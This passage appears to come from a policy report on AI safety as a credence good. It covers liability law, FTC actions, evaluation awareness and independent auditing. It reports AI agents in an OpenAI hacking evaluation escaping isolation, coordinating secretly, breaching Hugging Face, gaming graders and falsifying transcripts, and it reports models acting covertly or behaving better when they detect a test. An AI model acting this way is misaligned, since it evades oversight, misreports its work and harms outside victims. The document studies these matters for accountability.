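A vendor can choose whether to offer a warranty, but not whether product liability applies to it. Liability worked well in the laboratory markets for credence goods, but courts need evidence, and the security vendor usually has most of it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product however the vendor supplies it, including as an online service, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt.

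Several of its rules bear directly on hidden quality:

- Courts may treat weak cybersecurity as part of what makes a product defective, and a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a hacker exploited the flaw.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from its later updates, or from its failure to supply necessary safety updates.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses.

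The last of these helps with the difficulty of proof, which defeats many warranty claims. A vendor that withholds unfavourable test results can now lose the case for doing so. Strict liability also gives vendors a reason to look for flaws, because they are liable even for defects they didn't know about.

The directive does much less for the main buyers of security products. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose firewall failed still has to rely on its contract. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), compensation extends to medically recognised psychological harm and to the loss of data not used exclusively for work. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a court could decide that a firewall was not defective even though it missed a new method of attack.

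If, as a rough guess, victims win compensation after one breach in five and it covers half of their losses, the vendor expects to pay 10% of the cost of its failures. In Woods and Simpson's example, that would bring most of the gain from full cover. The guess may be too optimistic for small losses, since few people would go to court over a few hundred euros. Collective actions could help, and EU countries must now allow them for consumers.

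The new law will also take effect unevenly. Germany published its version on 27 October 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order suppliers and market regulators to disclose evidence, but their refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as still at an early stage in October. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

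Britain's Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a plan for separate EU rules on AI liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving it.

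### Penalties for false security claims

Governments can also punish a seller for false claims, even if nobody has suffered a loss. In the United States, this falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

In November 2020 the FTC accused Zoom, the video-call company, of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption since at least 2016. With end-to-end encryption only the participants hold the keys to a call, but Zoom kept keys that could have let it access its customers' meetings. Hundreds of millions of people had used the service without noticing, because a call with weaker encryption looks and sounds the same. Journalists revealed in March 2020 that the claim was false. Zoom settled by agreeing to run a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years.

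The second case concerned Evolv, whose scanners supposedly use AI to detect weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that its scanners would find all weapons and ignore harmless items. The complaint describes a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. Under a settlement with the FTC, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

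Investigators could check both claims because they were specific. An expert could find out who held Zoom's keys, and a school could have tested Evolv's scanner by carrying a knife through it. The FTC did not have to work out how many attacks either product had prevented. It would have had a much harder case against a firewall company that merely called its product the most secure on the market, because that claim is hard to disprove and the law tends to treat such boasts as ordinary salesmanship.

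Neither company paid a fine to the FTC, which generally cannot impose one for a first offence of this kind. It can do so if the company later violates the settlement. Suppose a false claim earns a vendor $10 million before anyone acts, and one such claim in ten leads to a case. Only a penalty above $100 million would then make such claims unprofitable on average. Private lawsuits add some deterrence. Zoom agreed in 2021 to pay $85 million to settle a class action over privacy and security, but users could sue only after somebody had exposed the problem.

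### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said it would cover unfair and deceptive practices and probably the harm that rogue AI systems could do to consumers. The FTC had taken its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

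Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some of the companies' marketing materials, and reportedly plans to question their top executives. The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

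A subpoena demands information but does not accuse the company of anything. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm that their products cause. He has also said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That remark could as easily put the blame on the user.

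The request for marketing materials may be the most important part, because the FTC can compare what a developer told the public about its safeguards with what the developer's staff wrote to each other at the time. Surveys of the security market could not establish whether vendors believed their own claims, since no outsider had seen their internal test results.

If it does bring cases, they will probably concern specific statements, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to run a particular test before every release than to disprove its claim that it takes safety seriously. Penalties for false claims therefore give developers a reason to make vaguer claims, unless another law, such as one requiring audits, requires them to be specific.

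## Which claims about AI safety can be checked

A claim can be precise and still be impossible for an outsider to check. An AI developer may say that its model scores 90% on a published exam, or that the model follows its instructions even when nobody is watching. Both claims are precise. Any customer can check the first by repeating the exam, but even the developer may be unable to find out how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

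### Who can check what

Most of what developers say about the safety of their systems concerns one of five things.

| Claim about | Who can check it | When | Closest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Any buyer with a sample of the work | Before buying | Search |
| Reliability in use | Buyers who later learn the right answer | After weeks or months | Experience, or credence if the right answer never emerges |
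| Resistance to misuse | Skilled testers, who can disprove it but not prove it | Before or after release | Credence for nearly all buyers |
| Behaviour outside tests | The developer in part, perhaps nobody fully | Often only after harm | Credence, even for the developer |
| Internal safety practice | Staff, and outsiders whom the developer lets in | At the time, or later from records | Credence for the public |

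A firm that wants a model to read invoices can try several models on a few hundred of its own invoices before it signs a contract. The firm learns more from this trial than from published scores, since developers choose which scores to publish.

Reliability is harder to judge because mistakes have to come to light first. A programmer soon finds out if a model's code crashes. But Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, point to programs that fail only in rare cases and to legal or medical advice that is wrong but persuasive to a layperson. They build on a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's predictions even after using them.

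A failed attack on a model proves little about its resistance to misuse, as with the security of a USB stick. Customers also have little stake in that resistance, because a firm that uses a model to read invoices loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack.

Some claims concern a developer's internal practice, such as that it ran certain tests before a release or that its safety staff can stop a release. The developer's staff know whether these claims are true, and an outsider with access to the records could find out. The public has to take them on trust only because it lacks that access. How much access evaluators get depends on what they can negotiate.

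### What tests leave out

Claims about behaviour outside tests are the hardest to check, partly because tests cover so few situations. A developer that runs 3,000 varied tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one such case in 1,000. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that customers' tasks resemble the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to systems of several agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

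The system also changes after the test. Developers release new versions often, and a model's behaviour depends on the instructions and software around it. OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer infrastructure when it is supposed to be solving a hacking exercise. It reports that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A result for one configuration may therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 for another. A business that builds its own agent on the same model may be using a configuration that nobody has tested.

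### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can notice this. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a working product. They scored each record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

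Given a randomly chosen test record and a randomly chosen real record, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the test record the higher score about 89% of the time. The weakest models do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models compared over time, each company's newest model did best.

Li and colleagues prompted the models to think about the question, so the models may notice less when nobody asks. They therefore treat their figures as an upper limit, but this holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of questions also affected the results, and the records of real use came from public sources that may not match any company's actual traffic.

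The best-known evidence that models behave differently because they notice a test comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or doing badly in a test on purpose. Covert actions became much rarer, though they did not disappear. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they thought they were taking a test and more often if they did not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

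That result comes from artificial situations designed to tempt the models, and the researchers inferred awareness from the models' written reasoning, which may leave things out. According to Li and colleagues, models that do not write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of it.

Later evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were taking a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that models in the o3 line reasoned more about how they would be graded as training went on, but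 still rarely recognised a test of their preferences and then chose against the grader's stated wishes. GPT-5.5 did this markedly more often, but only when the user's message contained those wishes.

So awareness of a test changes some models' behaviour in some settings, and nobody can yet say how much it distorts a given result. The distortion could be large. Take a model that breaks its rules in 10% of real cases but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it breaks the rules in 2% of them. The developer then trains the model further, and the rate in tests falls to 0.4%. There are two explanations:

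- Training cut the real rate from 10% to 2%, and the model still recognises 80% of tests.
- The real rate is still 10%, and the model now recognises 96% of tests.

The developer can truthfully report a fivefold improvement in either case. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may misbehave if it treats the test as a simulation with no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined in 2026 to issue an assessment of one of Anthropic's models, saying that the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. A buyer could learn more from this refusal than from a good score on the same tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) took another approach. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test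 as it did with real users. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders the access to a model's internals that this method requires.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

If outsiders can learn so little from tests, it matters whether the developer knows more. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented on this point. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the agents on computers that it meant to isolate from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks.

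*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

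OpenAI's technical report describes what the company noticed along the way:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
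- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the gaps it had found. It resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as one of its customers, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
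- On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had some of the relevant information for weeks without drawing the right conclusion. Some employees knew that agents were communicating and getting past their restrictions, but the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know how significant this was, or even that the board existed. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Security vendors have the same problem when programmers know about shortcuts that their managers don't.

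OpenAI could also have learned earlier that these models had increasingly cheated on their tasks during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI found the cheating when it reviewed the training after the attack, but the records already existed, so its earlier ignorance was partly due to not having looked hard enough. This is moral hazard if the company would have looked harder had customers and victims been able to see its effort.

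But probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the attack itself, even with perfect internal communication. Even investigators who could read the agents' reasoning disagree about the attack's purpose. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that many already considered their tasks impossible. The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the three investigators evaluated.

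OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances, and says the models lacked the safeguards of its products. That may be right, but almost nobody outside the company has been able to check it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the company's response or the claims in its report. The account of what OpenAI's staff noticed and the hundredfold figure therefore both come from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation would also have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the planned fixes address the causes. It could take weeks or months.

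The incident therefore supports both sides of the earlier argument over whether sellers know more than buyers. A developer knows, or could find out, much more than its customers about its own practices, so the lemons model applies to those practices. But it may know little more than they do about how its models will behave in a new situation, which is closer to Grigg's silver bullets. If OpenAI had said in June that it tested its models' hacking skills on isolated computers, the statement would have been false even though it matched what OpenAI intended.

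### Few sellers and many bystanders

Reputation should protect buyers of advanced AI better than it protects buyers of security products such as firewalls. Hundreds of vendors sell firewalls, most of them obscure, while only a few companies sell the most capable AI models. Journalists, researchers, regulators and rivals watch those companies closely. A large accident is hard to hide, especially when the victim is another company, and buyers can remember who caused it.

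However, scrutiny mostly reveals incidents, and these are an ambiguous sign of quality because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more of them. If customers punish disclosure, other developers have a reason to search less carefully. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said after the attack on Hugging Face that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If every leading developer has disclosed something similar, customers who want a leading model cannot punish disclosure by switching to a developer that has disclosed nothing.

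The problem is also worse for AI because an accident may harm people who bought nothing, whereas a bad firewall mostly harms the firm that bought it. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and misused somebody's account at another service. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. A perfectly informed customer who cared only about its own losses would have had little reason to leave OpenAI.

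Informing buyers is therefore not enough, as with security products that partly protect strangers. How much it helps depends on the share of the harm that customers bear. Imagine that an AI developer's accidents cause expected harm of $100 million a year if it spends nothing on safety, and that spending z million dollars reduces this to

100/(1 + z) million dollars.

Spending and harm together are lowest when z is 9. The remaining harm is then $10 million, and the total cost is $19 million. Now assume that customers know all of this but bear only a share b of the harm. They will pay for more safety only as long as it saves them at least what it costs, so competition leads the developer to choose

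1 + z = 10√b,

or to spend nothing if b is 1% or less.

| Share of harm that customers bear | Spending on safety ($ million) | Remaining harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 |

Information is worth a lot in the middle row, because without it buyers would pay for no safety and the harm would be $100 million. In the bottom row it is worth nothing, because informed and uninformed customers make the same choice. Large accidents are likely to resemble the bottom row, because most victims of a pandemic or a widespread power failure would not be customers of the developer that caused it, even if the developer had millions of customers.

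The example leaves out reasons for developers to be careful that don't depend on customers. An accident can damage the developer's own systems, as the July incident did when agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the incident. Staff, investors and some customers also care about strangers. These reasons have the same effect as a larger share b, but there is no reason to expect b to reach 100%. To close the gap, someone would have to make the developer pay for harm to outsiders or require it to take precautions.

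### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Even informed buyers may fail to reward quality. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated market with 330 online participants. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, which changed every round. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer.

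Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins on average. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants saw only the systems' names, or a measured accuracy score for each, or that score and the quality of the system's training data. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had a high score. Only the group with nine bad systems ever saw both measures.

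The table gives the expected gain, in coins per decision, from handing the decision over instead of working alone, assuming participants use the information sensibly.

| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.75 | +7.7 | not tested |
| 6 | −3 | +3 | not tested |
| 9 | −9.75 | −6.4 | +10.5 |

(The paper prints somewhat different figures for three and nine bad systems, which do not follow from its stated parameters. The signs are the same.)

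Participants should therefore have handed over every decision when three systems were bad. When six were bad, they should have done so only if they saw the accuracy scores. When nine were bad, they should have kept every decision unless they had full information. They actually handed over about 60%, 48% and 33% of decisions in the three markets, averaged over the groups that saw either names only or accuracy scores. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds.

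Accuracy scores helped people choose a better system but did not change how often they used one. Over ten decisions, the scores raised earnings by about 36 coins when three systems were bad and by about 24 when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance.

With full information, participants could pick out the one good system every time, yet they handed over only 57.7% of decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own judgement, like to stay in control or distrust AI even when they have the facts. The group had only 30 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a seller who had proved its quality beyond doubt would still have lost about two sales in five.

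The experiment is less favourable to buyers than a real market in some ways. No one would sell a system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and customers can normally stay with a system that has served them well. Prices were fixed and no one played the sellers, so the experiment cannot show whether good systems would leave the market.

However, participants learned after every round whether the answer had been right. AI advice was an experience good in this market, so the experiment tested disclosure under easier conditions than those for most safety claims. If people learn so little about quality from 30 prompt and accurate results, they will probably learn even less about a model's resistance to misuse, where they see no results.

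### Certificates that few users understand

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Zhang and colleagues study how a developer's incentives change when only some users understand a certificate. In their model, two firms choose between a basic AI model and a more reliable one, which is slower, costs more to run and requires upfront investment. The reliable firm can buy a certificate, which is always truthful. All users of the reliable model benefit from its fewer errors, but only those who understand the certificate will pay extra for the model.

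In a simplified version, the certificate is free and a fixed share of users understand it. Fewer errors make the model worth $12 more to each user than the basic model, its slower speed makes it worth $1 less, and it costs $2 more to run. Each user also finds one of the two firms more convenient, which lets both charge $10 for the basic model. Each firm sells to half the users, so it earns an average of $5 per user across the whole market.

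If a quarter of users understand the certificate, the average user values the reliable model at only $2 more than the basic one (a quarter of $12, minus $1). The firm can then charge $12, which just covers the extra running cost, and still sell to half the users. It earns $5, as before, so it will not invest.

| Users who understand the certificate | Most a firm would invest, per user in the market | What the investment is worth to users and firms together |
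|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | $4.50 |
| 50% | $1.05 | $4.93 |
| 100% | $3.45 | $5.63 |

When half of users understand, a $3 investment would therefore be worthwhile for society, but neither firm makes it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap and blame it on users' limited understanding. Nobody builds the better product in the first place, unlike in Akerlof's model, where better products leave the market. In this example, a gap remains even when everyone understands, because competition prevents a firm from collecting the full value of its better product. Education and clearer certificates therefore narrow the trap but don't remove it.

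Liability, by contrast, doesn't require users to understand anything. Suppose the firm selling the basic model has to pay an extra $4 per user for the harm its errors cause. Even if only a quarter of users understand the certificate, a firm would now invest up to $1.42 in the reliable model instead of nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn that heavy liability can also keep useful products off the market or make models refuse too many requests, and that some harms are hard to trace to one provider. They suggest reducing liability for firms that pass certain audits, which would help only if the audits were strict.

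The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real AI product. It also assumes that certificates are truthful, so its conclusions about certification are optimistic given the record of security seals.

### Safety-washing

A developer can try to get the rewards of safety without being safe. An online essay, *Beware safety-washing*, defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it is not. The name comes from greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. Its tactics include focusing on whichever notion of safety is most convenient and setting up a safety team that gets publicity but little power. The essay argues that a company has less reason to be safe if it can get the benefit of looking safe in this way. If enough companies do this, the result is pooling, where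 outsiders can't tell safe companies from unsafe ones.

One reply is that such efforts can do some good even if a company makes them for show, as the essay concedes. A safety team with little power may still find a serious flaw, just as a weak certification scheme may still make applicants fix something. The essay also notes that a company that takes the risks of AI seriously has a selfish reason to be careful. Some of what developers publish is also informative. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety, although he called the industry's transparency "quite poor". Mallen said that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals far beyond the task.

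The accusation is also hard to check. From outside, a safety team without power looks much like one with power until the team disagrees with the company, and the public may not hear of the disagreement. A reader of the essay commented that anyone who could stop companies from merely pretending to address concerns could probably also solve deceptive alignment, the problem of a model that only pretends to share its makers' aims. In both cases, outsiders see good behaviour and have to work out whether it would continue if no one were watching.

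### Whether business customers pay for safety

Safety-washing would matter less if large customers ignored the publicity and paid for actual safety. Businesses have more money and expertise than households, and many already ask their software suppliers for security reports. Zhang and colleagues write that companies using AI where mistakes are costly often require audits of their suppliers, but they give no data. No published study seems to have measured whether business customers pay more for a safer model, or whether they leave a developer after an accident.

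Even good evidence of such demand would need careful interpretation. A company may require an audit because its purchasing department needs a document for its files, as often happens with SOC 2 reports. A business has good reasons to pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete its databases or leak its data, and it can notice some of these failures. It has much less reason to pay for a model that won't help strangers attack somebody else, so high spending on reliability would not show that customers reward safety that protects the public.

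## Independent evaluation of AI developers

A company's purchasing department can ask an AI developer whether it tested a model before release, but it cannot go into the developer's offices to check. A few outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, have more access and can test AI systems or examine developers' safety practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that probably only a few hundred people did this work full-time at the start of 2026. METR, the non-profit that helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

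### Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

Most evaluators test a model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested, among other things, how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived its overseers and how well it could hack computers.

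Some evaluators review the developer's own reasoning instead. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further, and outside reviewers saw early drafts of its risk assessment.

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Its funding comes mainly from donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and it does not take donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free access to those companies' models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

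Refusing payment also makes it harder to hire. METR's head wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR has to compete with AI developers for staff who understand the latest safety research. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators should receive fair compensation for their work. A paid evaluator may also sell the developer something else, or sell the developer's products. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms under a separate business relationship, and NPR found no mention of this in the two companies' press releases.

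METR's refusal of money removes one source of pressure on it, but even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission for its next job. California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. A Common Criteria laboratory that fears losing a customer is under similar pressure.

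The developer also decides how much time the evaluator gets. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for minimum working conditions, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. Access is usually limited too. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, and that developers sometimes changed the model during a test.

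Developers often have a say in what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR still reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Required approval therefore doesn't block every unflattering result, but readers cannot know what an evaluator left out or decided not to propose.

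For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined developers' most capable internal models and wrote each developer a private report. After the developers approved which confidential details METR could disclose, it wrote a public report. In November 2026, METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this study as heavily redacted. An evaluator that has read the full version of a document can partly address the problem of redactions by saying publicly whether they are reasonable, as METR did for an earlier safety document.

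### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who know where the problems are. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that all three employees more than once broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

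The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. METR declined to comment.

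Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, acknowledges that OpenAI may have legal reasons for this, but he is sceptical of the company because of its record. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because somebody whose job is to talk to outsiders about confidential matters can easily break a confidentiality rule, particularly an unclear one.

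The three researchers asked OpenAI's leaders to keep their promise to bring evaluators into the company, to preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to let staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement carries no information. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Outsiders could learn more from those rules, because they could compare them with what the company does.

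Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they probably make staff more cautious with evaluators. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after working with METR may say less, even without knowing why he was dismissed.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms.

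| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and how well its monitoring works | Sets its own priorities within the run and the access agreed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
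| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI says the assessors will receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessor needs. This is a big improvement, because Brundage and colleagues found in January that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or the inside of a model.

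OpenAI gives its assessors less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff they can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

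Apollo Research negotiated publication terms that let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They let readers count a developer's refusal against it, as Milgrom's buyers do when a salesman withholds information.

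The four also differ in how independent they are. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but a report written mainly for the developer does less to inform outsiders.

An evaluator's work is itself hard to judge. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators disclosed this, but a report that left it out would have looked just as thorough.

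### The AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" could mean a week spent questioning a chatbot or years spent inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

They are particularly worried about audits that are accurate about the part examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An audit may cover the well-behaved public product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The product's settings may change after the audit, or components that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its training systems open to thieves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument from the Hugging Face attack, that testing only the finished model could not have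 caught problems that arose much earlier in development.

| Level | What auditors examine | What an outsider can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over weeks or a few months, with versions that have safeguards switched off and some internal documents | Standard tests and the documents revealed no glaring problem in this system | Practice may differ from the documents, and other systems may be worse |
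| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, over months, with internal records and staff interviews | Where auditors looked, the company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules | Areas outside the sample, or a long-running effort to conceal something |
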